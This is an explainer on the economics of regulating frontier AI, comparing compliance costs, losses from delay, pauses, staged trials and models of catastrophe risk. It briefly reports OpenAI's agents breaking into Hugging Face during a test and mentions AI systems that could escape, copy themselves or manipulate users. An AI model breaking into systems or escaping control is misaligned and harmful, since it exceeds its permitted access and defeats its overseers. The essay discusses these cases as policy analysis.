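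| Computing used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of the hardware, which a developer can reuse for other models. If a tenth of the hardware price were counted towards GPT-4, the estimated cost would rise from 0.22 to about 1.2 per cent of the investment in that model. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, and its estimate leaves out the cost of fixing a model that fails a test. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be 0.7 per cent of the investment in the largest model.

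There are few estimates of what the rules now in force cost. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers security measures as well as evaluations and incident reports, according to METR (2026). The 2023 estimate didn't include the cost of protecting a model from theft, which could be much higher than the cost of documenting it. Companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, have to show compliance in another way.

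The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, estimates in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that complying with an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have taken a company 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year. At $395 an hour, a market rate for software engineers, the upper figure comes to $1.1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the law's main duties cover, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version lets developers publish the required information in the model documentation that many already produce.

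The Illinois audit doesn't seem to have a public price yet. An auditor has to check that a developer's safety processes work as intended, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), so reading documents won't be enough. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest covered company and 0.01 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

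A less visible drawback of California's SB 53 is that it gives developers a reason to promise less in their safety frameworks. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Promising less can reduce a developer's legal risk and save it money, but it also makes the law less effective.

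Opponents of the EU's rules often cite much higher figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) mentions compliance costs of up to €400,000, or 17 per cent of development costs, for some AI systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 per cent to a 2021 study, published before the EU planned separate rules for general-purpose models. The percentage may be right for a small company that makes hiring software, but €400,000 is 0.02 per cent of the cost of a €2 billion frontier model.

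### Are official estimates too low?

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for AEI, Rinehart (2025) argues that governments underestimate the cost of AI rules. To test three official estimates, he asked the language models ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as company compliance officers and estimate how many hours each rule would require in the first year and in later years. Two of the rules came from California privacy law. The third was a federal proposal that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

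| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

All three models predicted higher costs than the official figures for later years under the California rules. The first-year results are much less consistent. For the federal rule, the closest of the three rules to frontier regulation, ChatGPT's and Grok's estimates were both within 16 per cent of the official one. Rinehart also had no record of actual hours to compare the answers with. His test shows the official figures are uncertain, but it can't show they are too low.

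Rinehart has better evidence on wages. California's economists assumed that staff would carry out risk assessments for $56.40 an hour, but a small business may have to hire a consultant for $148. The same 120 hours would then cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. He also cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal estimates, which found large errors in both directions. One estimate was up to $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

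Rinehart's ten-year totals look about ten times too large. The official figures for California's risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year. Over ten years, these add up to less than $0.8 billion even without discounting, but he reports between $4 billion and $7 billion. His total for automated decisions has the same problem.

Even the corrected totals reach hundreds of millions or billions of dollars because the privacy rules could apply to more than 52,000 businesses. The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover fifteen companies at most. If each needed Claude's figure of 1,140 hours at $395 an hour, together they would pay less than $7 million a year. Errors in official hour counts therefore have very little effect on the total cost of laws that cover only frontier developers, though they matter a great deal when a law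 covers most of the economy.

### The price of delay

Delay costs more than compliance because it affects everyone who would have used the product. The loss is roughly:

D = f × B × m / 12

B is the yearly benefit of AI once it is in wide use, m is the number of months lost, and f is the share of the benefit that depends on the delayed models. The formula works even if the benefit takes decades to build up, because if the whole process happens six months later, society still loses half a year of the full benefit, before discounting.

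In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Joshua Levine cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 per cent within a few years. Levine calls these forecasts very optimistic, so 2 per cent can serve as a modest estimate and 10 per cent as a high one. World output is about $110 trillion, so the gain would be $2.2 trillion a year at 2 per cent and $11 trillion at 10 per cent.

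Medical advances can be worth as much again. About 170,000 people die every day (Nick Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026), or about 62 million a year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented 1 per cent of these deaths, each year of delay would result in 620,000 more deaths. The table uses a value of $10 million per life and an f of 1, which means that the rule delays all of AI's benefits.

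| Delay | Output lost, modest forecast | Output lost, high forecast | Lives lost if AI prevents 1% of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.18 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 52,000 ($0.5 trillion) |
| 6 months | $1.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion | 310,000 ($3.1 trillion) |
| 2 years | $4.4 trillion | $22 trillion | 1.2 million ($12 trillion) |

The figures in the table are upper limits for most rules, because f is usually well below 1. A rule that holds back next year's model doesn't stop hospitals and companies from using this year's, which many of them don't yet fully use. If half of the benefit depends on future models, every figure halves.

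Delaying a model by six months may delay the cures it helps find by less than six months, because new drugs still need clinical trials. If there are already more promising drugs than trials can test, finding another one sooner doesn't save more lives. The figure of $10 million per life is American, and poorer countries would normally use a lower one. An analyst who lowers it for lives lost to delay has to lower it for lives lost in a catastrophe as well.

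A rule can cause much more delay than it specifies. Suppose a regulator takes three months to review each model. If developers can work on the next model during the review, each model reaches the public three months late, and the total loss is three months of benefits. If developers have to wait for approval before starting the next model, the delay adds up to thirty months over ten generations of models.

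The loss from delay also grows if AI permanently raises the growth rate. In Jones's 2024 scenario, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, so a one-year delay leaves output about 7 per cent lower in every later year, although each lost dollar would matter less by then.

Either side can use these estimates, depending on how large a catastrophe it assumes. In the modest forecast, a six-month delay of all AI costs $1.1 trillion in output. If the catastrophe would destroy $50 trillion of output, the delay would have to lower its probability by 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, more than the whole risk that the median forecasts imply for a decade. But human extinction would cost $80,000 trillion at the usual value of a life. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 19,000, even after counting the 310,000 lives as part of its cost.

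### Bostrom's case against long delays

Bostrom thinks people underestimate what it costs to wait. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, the launch increases life expectancy when:

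(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends on counting a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year today. At the 3 per cent discount rate that Bostrom uses in other versions of the model, the limit falls to about 44 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent without discounting.

How long to wait before launching is more relevant to regulation than whether to launch now or never. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, he finds that the best delay is usually between a few months and a few years, though it is longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many scenarios, he favors reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because developers can learn most about safety by studying the actual system.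 He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

His models probably exaggerate the harm from a short delay, because they use a death rate of one person in 40 each year, or about 200 million people worldwide. That is more than three times the 62 million implied by his figure of 170,000 deaths a day. In the version without discounting, if the current risk is 10 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. With the actual death rate, the threshold would be about 0.6 points.

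Bostrom counts only people alive today, which favours speed. Even their interests differ, because an 85-year-old may not survive a five-year delay that a healthy 20-year-old can easily wait out.

Bostrom's conclusions have angered some people who worry about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter feared that people would use a narrow calculation as a general argument for speed. Bostrom apparently replied that the paper examines one moral perspective and that he wouldn't necessarily endorse it overall. Even from that perspective, the paper, like Jones's, mainly argues against a ban or a very long pause, and it supports a short period of testing.

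### Innovation and small firms

Some of the most valuable products a rule prevents may be ones nobody has thought of yet. Levine argues that legislators overlook this cost because they can see the harm an AI product does, but not the drug or company that never existed. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so restricting it can slow progress in many industries.

Levine's main evidence is a comparison with Europe, where he thinks precautionary rules have held back technology. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Of the world's 50 largest, 36 are American and three are European. In 2023, American start-ups received 165 per cent more venture capital than European ones. Levine adds that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was especially hard on start-ups and helped large companies that could afford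 compliance departments.

The gap is real, but the comparison can't show how much of it regulation caused. Europe also has more fragmented markets, many languages and less venture capital, and Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were already huge when the GDPR took effect in 2018. A better test would be to compare similar companies just above and below the threshold of a particular law.

In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the pro-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel argues that regulators should prove that a problem exists, define success, compare several solutions and rank them. He is most critical of licensing, which he expects to protect large companies from start-ups and open-source developers. He cites occupational licences, which restrict who may work in a profession and often do little to improve quality. His warning about competition is useful, but the effects of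 licensing hairdressers are weak evidence about the effects of licensing AI systems that might help someone make a bioweapon.

Broughel's example of a harmful delay is golden rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years. European rules contributed to the delay, but most of the people who needed the rice lived in poor countries. Regulators, like developers, can therefore make decisions whose harms fall mainly on others.

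Broughel also prefers resilience, which means letting society grow richer and deal with problems as they arise, to preventing problems in advance. In his table of eight possible situations, resilience is clearly better in four and prevention in none. But three of the four are cases where prevention can't work or advanced AI is impossible, and the fourth assumes that AI is harmless. Counting situations also ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. Broughel accepts strict oversight when harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and his example is software that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce. His disagreement with supporters of strict rules is therefore partly about the probability of catastrophe.

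How much a law burdens small firms depends on whom it covers. Thierer (2025), a technology policy analyst, told Congress that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months. He asked them to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different rules. But most bills never become law. State legislators introduced more than 600 in 2024, and governors signed fewer than 100 of them, according to Levine. The entrepreneur would also fall far below the thresholds of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

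Those thresholds matter because, by The Future Society's figures, the same duties take up nearly 20 times as large a share of investment for a developer training a model with 10^24 operations as for one using 10^26. A start-up with a budget of €2 million would have to spend about 40 per cent of it on compliance. Loring (2026) describes in *New York's RAISE Act* how the state's legislators agreed to replace a threshold based on computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million. By contrast, California's failed SB 1047 would have imposed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power as well as developers, according to CSIS.

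High thresholds may reduce the share of the risk that the law removes, because an exempt company with little revenue could still train a dangerous model. The law can also hurt small companies that it exempts. Many start-ups build their products on frontier models, so a rule that delays a large developer's model delays the start-ups too.

### Enforcement and slow regulators

A disclosure law needs relatively few officials. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules as well as receive reports. If such an office employed 100 specialists at $400,000 each per year, including overheads, it would cost $40 million a year.

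A licensing agency needs staff who can test frontier models, and Levine doubts that governments can attract enough technical talent. If a staff shortage delayed every frontier model by a month, the worldwide loss in the modest forecast would be $18 billion, even if only a tenth of AI's benefits depended on those models. For that sum, the agency could employ 45,000 more specialists at the same salary. Strict rules also give companies a reason to follow the letter of the law while avoiding its purpose, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out, and regulators have to spend money finding out which ones do.

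### Could weak rules lead to stricter ones?

Light regulation could eventually lead to excessive regulation if an accident caused a political backlash. Two witnesses made this argument at a congressional hearing covered in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network blamed a "regulatory overcorrection" for much of America's shortage of nuclear energy and said that sensible AI rules now could prevent the same mistake. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that an accident would lead to extreme overregulation without a federal framework in place.

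Suppose, as an invented example, that weak rules leave a 20 per cent chance of an accident that leads to an unnecessary two-year halt in AI. In the modest forecast with f at 1, the halt would cost $4.4 trillion, so the expected loss is $0.88 trillion. A rule that halved that chance would be worth $0.44 trillion for this reason alone. If the accident showed that AI was too dangerous, though, the halt could be justified, and an analyst shouldn't count its full cost as a loss.

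The history of nuclear power supports only part of the argument. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, killed nobody, according to a witness in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* on nuclear energy. A backlash can therefore be far larger than the harm that caused it. But nuclear plants needed federal licences before the accident, so strict rules didn't prevent the backlash. They may have made it easier, since an agency that issues licences can tighten its conditions without a new law.

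A backlash also isn't inevitable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the White House responded with a voluntary accord. The risk of a backlash is a good reason to prevent accidents that would frighten the public, but the nuclear case doesn't show that stricter rules in general would make one less likely.

### Disclosure, licensing and pauses

The main cost of a disclosure law is compliance. If fifteen developers each spent $1.1 million a year, the upper estimate for the RAISE Act, they would pay about $17 million a year in total. A yearly audit of procedures would add to this, but it needn't delay a release. If a law does delay releases, the delay quickly costs more than compliance. In the modest forecast, delaying all AI by one day costs $6 billion, about 350 times the yearly total for disclosure.

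The largest costs of a licensing regime are delay and lost competition. A three-month review would cost about $0.55 trillion in the modest forecast if all of AI's benefits depended on new models, or $0.11 trillion if a fifth of them did. This assumes that developers can keep working on the next model during the review. The cost of lost competition is harder to estimate and would continue for as long as the system lasted. If licensing kept out rivals and raised prices by 5 per cent in a $1 trillion market, customers would pay up to $50 billion more a year. Most of that would be a transfer to the licensed companies, so society would lose mainly because customers used less AI and missed out on products that the excluded companies would have invented.

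Nearly all of the cost of a pause comes from delay. Developers have less to document, though governments have to watch for secret training. If half of AI's benefits depended on more capable models, a two-year pause on training them would cost $2.2 trillion in the modest forecast and $11 trillion in the high one. A pause that also stopped companies from using existing models would cost about twice as much.

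## Is it better to act early or to wait and learn?

A pause or a long review delays useful products, but it also gives people time to find out how dangerous AI is. A government could instead keep light rules for a few years and tighten them if evidence of danger grows. Both plans depend on learning more about the risk, but one starts with strict rules and the other with light ones.

### What is it worth to find out first?

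In the earlier invented example, the strict regime has a net cost of $0.4 trillion over ten years and breaks even if the probability of catastrophe, p, is 2 per cent. Suppose p is either 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, and the government thinks both equally likely. At 0.1 per cent the strict regime loses $0.38 trillion, and at 5 per cent it gains $0.6 trillion. Choosing it now is therefore worth $0.11 trillion on average.

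If the government could learn p before choosing, it would adopt the strict regime only when p was 5 per cent. It would gain $0.6 trillion half of the time and lose nothing the other half, for an average gain of $0.30 trillion. That is $0.19 trillion more than it could expect if it chose without knowing p, and this difference is the value of the information. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until such information arrives.

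Information is worth something only if it could change the decision. A test that identifies the true p 80 per cent of the time would be worth about $0.09 trillion. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because the strict regime would still have a small positive value on average after a reassuring result, so the government would adopt it whatever the test showed.

Even a decade without a catastrophe would barely change the government's estimate of p, so a plan to wait and learn must rely on better evidence, such as experiments, outside tests of models or reports of near misses.

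### Which mistakes can a government undo?

Some policy has to be in force while the evidence comes in. Suppose the government will know p after two years, and that costs and risks are spread evenly over the decade. The table shows the average value, compared with keeping light rules throughout, of starting with each regime and then switching if the evidence favours a switch and one is possible.

| | Start strict ($ trillion) | Start light ($ trillion) |
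|---|---|---|
| The government can reverse either choice | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| It can't repeal strict rules | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| It can't recall what developers release under light rules | 0.26 | 0 |
| It can do neither | 0.11 | 0 |

In the last two rows, two years of light rules leave so much in circulation that a later strict regime could remove only 10 per cent of the remaining risk instead of 40. That regime wouldn't be worth its cost even at p = 5 per cent, so the government would never adopt it.

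If the government can reverse either choice, it should start with whichever looks better today, because it will learn p either way. When the two are nearly tied, irreversibility can decide between them. The government has a reason to start with light rules if strict ones would never be repealed, and a reason to hold back releases if they can't be recalled.

Both light and strict AI regulation can have effects that are hard to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in a day, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. Strict rules can also be hard to undo, because a licensing agency and the companies it protects may defend the licences long after the evidence stops supporting them. The harm from delay can be permanent too, as when a patient dies waiting for a delayed treatment. The argument from irreversibility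 therefore favours strict rules only in some cases, most strongly for models that could cause a permanent disaster and least for products such as hiring software, where a legislature can correct its mistakes.

### Adopting a technology that might turn out to be harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which adopting a new technology can be irreversible. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has widespread harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back. One of the paper's examples is education, where it might be impossible to remove chatbots from schools even after it became clear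 that they harmed learning.

A planner who cares about everyone's income should let a sector switch when:

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current belief that the disaster will happen at some point, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration these start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. A sector should switch at the start only if its yearly gain would exceed 0.5 per cent of what it would lose by being stuck.

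If nothing goes wrong, the belief μ falls to about 8 per cent after twenty years and 3 per cent after forty. As it falls, more sectors should switch to the new technology, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The next table applies the formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

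| Years since the start | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do exceeds what it produces. As in the earlier calculations, a more valuable technology makes each month of delay a larger loss, but here the permanent damage grows as well. When output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead. A few years' delay then gives up only a small share of that benefit, while being stuck with a harmful technology loses all of it. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth calls for faster adoption, although gradual adoption is still best.

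Private firms in this model switch too early because they weigh the same gain against only the damage they would bear themselves. In one illustration, sectors face damage of four times their output, but firms count only half of that damage. With 2.6 per cent growth, about 92 per cent of sectors would have switched after thirty years, whereas the best level is 29 per cent.

Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Social media companies could profit from AI-made disinformation that does great harm to democracy, so a sector that should wait longest might adopt it first. A single tax on all users of the technology would slow adoption but couldn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, a government can always improve on laissez-faire by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has turned out to be fairly safe. They see the EU's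 tighter rules for "high risk" uses of AI as a version of this.

The forty and sixty years depend on several assumptions:

- Some sectors can't switch back. If they all could, η would be zero and each should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive.
- People learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by pointing out that many misuses come to light without wide adoption.
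- The two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting costs little at first. If the new one were already twice as productive, 26 per cent of sectors should switch at once in the slower-growth case.
- The new technology can't grow faster than the discount rate of 4 per cent. That rules out the growth of 10 per cent or more in the work of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner.

The assumption about learning is the most doubtful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". If he is right, a government that holds back adoption also limits what people can learn about the risks. The later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites work by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning through use can justify faster adoption as long as people can reverse it.

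The model is also about the use of a technology that already exists. It supports keeping AI out of some jobs for a while, but it is less useful for judging laws on frontier AI, because an AI system could escape or help a terrorist before any ordinary business has adopted it.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

The textbook remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm a product does to other people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that this tax can fail when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society.

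Suppose users would pay $10 billion for a new AI system. The regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will do $200 billion of harm to others, an expected loss of $20 billion. The developer puts the chance at 1 per cent, an expected loss of $2 billion. Even if the law makes it pay for all the harm, the developer expects to make $8 billion and releases the system, while the regulator expects society to lose $10 billion. A developer who was certain that the system was harmless would not be deterred by liability of any size. This problem adds to the judgment-proof problem, since it arises even when the developer could pay in full.

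The regulator could charge its own estimate of the harm in advance, and a charge of $20 billion would stop this release. But there is an earlier decision that taxes handle badly, which is how many people should try the system first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but it exposes more people to it. In the model, a trial with n users succeeds in producing information with probability (n/K)^a, where K is the number of users that makes success certain. The best size is:

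n = K × (aΛN/K)^(1/(1 − a)), up to a maximum of K

N is the population, and Λ measures the expected benefit of being able to release the system after a good result relative to the expected loss from letting one more person try it now. If N is 100 million, K is 1 million, a is one half and Λ is 0.005, the best trial has 62,500 users and a one-in-four chance of producing information. A developer whose Λ is twice as high would want 250,000 users. In this model, developers have a higher Λ than society because they expect good results more often and bear only a small part of the harm.

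A tax could reduce the trial to the right size, but the correct rate depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator can't observe. The developer would pretend to be more worried in order to pay less. A single rate for everyone makes some developers test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that direct limits solve the problem in their model:

1. The regulator allows full release if the uncertainty about harm is low. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of trial users.
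2. After the trial, the regulator either allows release to everyone or makes the developer withdraw the system.

The policy doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes, and it also works when the developer couldn't pay for the harm. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced something similar for finance in 2015, a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than fifty other regulators have followed. Pilot schemes for self-driving cars work similarly.

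Developers sometimes limit a release themselves. In the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April. Their theory predicts that a developer who is unsure enough will also want a trial, but will make it too large. A voluntary trial also gives no regulator the power to stop the full release that follows.

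The proof assumes that a trial does only limited harm and that withdrawing the model ends the harm completely. These assumptions are plausible for a chatbot that manipulates its users, but much less so for a model that could copy itself or be stolen during the trial. OpenAI's agents were in a test with no customers when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Limiting the number of users does not address dangers like these, so approval has to come before the most dangerous tests, with conditions on how the developer contains the model.

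The result also depends on judging what is best by society's beliefs. If the regulator shares those beliefs and they are much too pessimistic, the same two steps will keep good systems off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues note that taxing away all of a developer's revenue for running the wrong size of trial would work as well as limiting user numbers. They argue only against an ordinary tax at a constant rate per user.

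### Does existential risk call for all or nothing?

Gradual adoption and staged approval are intermediate policies. Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, argues that the best policy for existential risk is at one extreme. In his model, a government chooses how intensively society uses AI and how much protection to buy against existential risk, from none to a fixed maximum. For ordinary risks, he finds that the government allows more AI until the extra harm equals the extra benefit. For existential risk, the best amount of protection is either zero or the maximum, depending on how effective regulation is.

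This is because each unit of protection in the model removes the same amount of risk at the same cost, so if the first unit is worth buying, all of them are. The same is true of the hypothetical strict regime if the government can apply any fraction of it, with costs and benefits in proportion. The government should then apply the whole regime above 2 per cent and none of it below.

Most safety measures probably don't work like that, since a developer would start with the cheapest and most useful tests. Suppose instead that a quarter of the regime has a quarter of the net cost but delivers half of the risk reduction. At p = 2 per cent, the full regime still only breaks even, but the quarter-strength version gains $0.1 trillion. Jones's model of safety spending also has diminishing returns, and the best levels of spending in it are intermediate.

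Herzog concludes that governments should prohibit applications that carry existential risk and regulate other AI lightly or not at all. Leaving the dangerous applications unregulated would be equally consistent with his mathematics, and he chooses prohibition partly because the risk is hard to quantify. His estimate of "normal" AI risk, a probability of 0.002 to 0.006 per cent by 2100, deserves little weight because he derives it from American productivity growth, which contains no information about AI accidents. He then multiplies this probability by the value of all eight billion human lives to get a cost of $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion, but that value is the right loss to use only for extinction.

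His all-or-nothing result may still hold for some decisions. A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, and partly secure containment of a dangerous model may be no better than none.

### What a pause does to the risk

Waiting can reveal how large the risk is. It can also reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines when that reduction in risk justifies a pause. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable models and doing safety research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates all software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task.

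The hazard rate is the probability per month of losing control of AI for good, given that it hasn't happened yet. It combines state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, so it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, so it depends on how far the company advances, not on how long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same percentage. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

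In the simplest version, the company returns after the pause to exactly the path it was on. A pause of d months then changes cumulative hazard by:

ΔH = (w/s − R) × (1 − e^(−sd))

- w is the hazard per month of standing still with the current model.
- s is the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard during the pause.
- R is the hazard that still lies ahead.

The pause lowers the risk if s × R is greater than w, that is, if a month of research removes more future danger than a month of waiting adds. If safety research achieves nothing, the formula reduces to ΔH = w × d. The company has then spent d extra months exposed to the current model and is no better prepared for the next one.

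Gan starts from a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The initial model has a hazard of only 0.00235 a month, and a month of safety work at the usual level cuts all later hazard by 8.3 per cent. The table applies the formula to a twelve-month pause at the beginning.

| What happens during the pause | Probability of catastrophe |
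|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Safety research makes no progress | 76% |
| All computing power serves customers, and safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate | 57% |
| Safety work continues as usual | 40% |
| Computing power for capability research moves to safety | 15% |

A pause near the end is far more dangerous. About three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the current model is already powerful and little time is left for new knowledge to reduce the risk. With the usual safety work, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the risk. A one-month pause just before the end that produced no useful safety work would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 86 per cent.

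Bostrom instead argues for pausing just before full deployment, but he expects safety research to be most productive then, whereas Gan's main case assumes it is equally productive throughout. When Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause moves to about month nine. Even under those assumptions, the later pause gains only three percentage points over pausing at the start.

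A pause without safety progress usually only adds exposure, but it can reduce risk if the company's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, because the company can then move through the later, more dangerous stages faster when it resumes. In the scenario, a twelve-month pause of this kind lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points if it comes at the start, but raises it if it begins after about month thirteen. The benefit disappears if catching up quickly is itself dangerous, which is a common worry about pauses.

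Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both risk and delay. The first limit caps the monthly risk at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The second allows no stage of development to arrive more than a year late, which stands in for the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as in the main case, no rule can meet both limits. At 69 per cent or more, a company can meet both by spending a year only on safety, then repeating its original path with a larger stock of chips and putting all the spare ones into safety. At 69 per cent productivity, this plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for thirty months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

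It would also be worth paying a good deal to measure how much safety research reduces risk. If a regulator could be sure that this research was at least as productive as in the main case, it would need to take from customers only 4.1 per cent of the value they would otherwise get.

### More safety research without a pause

A company can also do more safety research without delaying new capabilities, by giving customers less computing power. In the main scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), capability research gets half of the computing power, customers get 45 per cent and safety research gets 5 per cent. The regulator lets the company move enough computing power from customers to safety research that customers lose 11.5 per cent of the service they would have had during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, while every new capability still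 arrives on its original date.

If safety gets most of this extra computing power early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in a version with a lower starting danger. Cumulative hazard drops by about half in both cases because Gan keeps safety research equally effective in the second version. Slowing capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one further percentage point at this cost to customers.

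A reduction of a half would be better than the 40 per cent in the invented strict regime, and the cost looks modest. But both preprints use calibrated models and have no measured data on safety progress. The 75 per cent and the judgement that a regime of outside risk assessments could lower it to 40 per cent both come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan treats that regime as a twelve-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the formula gives 40 per cent. The 40 per cent in the table above is therefore an input, and the falls to 51 and 14 per cent depend on it.

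Some of the other inputs have a little evidence to support them. For example, Anthropic reported that safety used about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of 2026, and that its spending on computing power doubled in about six months. Neither figure shows whether the research makes a catastrophe less likely. The models are more useful for finding out which assumption matters than for predicting what a law would achieve.

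### Could faster progress be safer?

People who favour speed can also use the distinction between state and step hazard. If the present situation is dangerous and a safer one lies ahead, moving slowly prolongs the danger. Gan cites a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who show that faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself risky.

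Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe from things like engineered pandemics until better technology removes it, and that developing the technology carries a one-time 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Shortening development from a hundred years to fifty would cut the total risk from about 14 per cent to 9.6 per cent, because people would face the yearly risk for half as long.

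Acemoglu and Lensman describe an earlier model by Aschenbrenner in which risk rises as an economy grows, then falls once society moves enough researchers into safety work. Richer people are more willing to pay for that shift, so faster growth could make it happen sooner.

Both versions work only if the danger eventually ends. If each new technology creates a new danger, reaching it sooner doesn't end the exposure. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts, perhaps because a system still under human control can help make its successors safe. The case for speed is weaker for someone who expects the greatest danger to begin at that point.

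The argument also fails if moving faster makes the steps more dangerous. In the invented example, doubling the speed is no longer worthwhile once it raises the one-time risk from 5 to about 9.6 per cent. Such an increase could easily happen if developers skipped tests or had less time to learn from earlier models.

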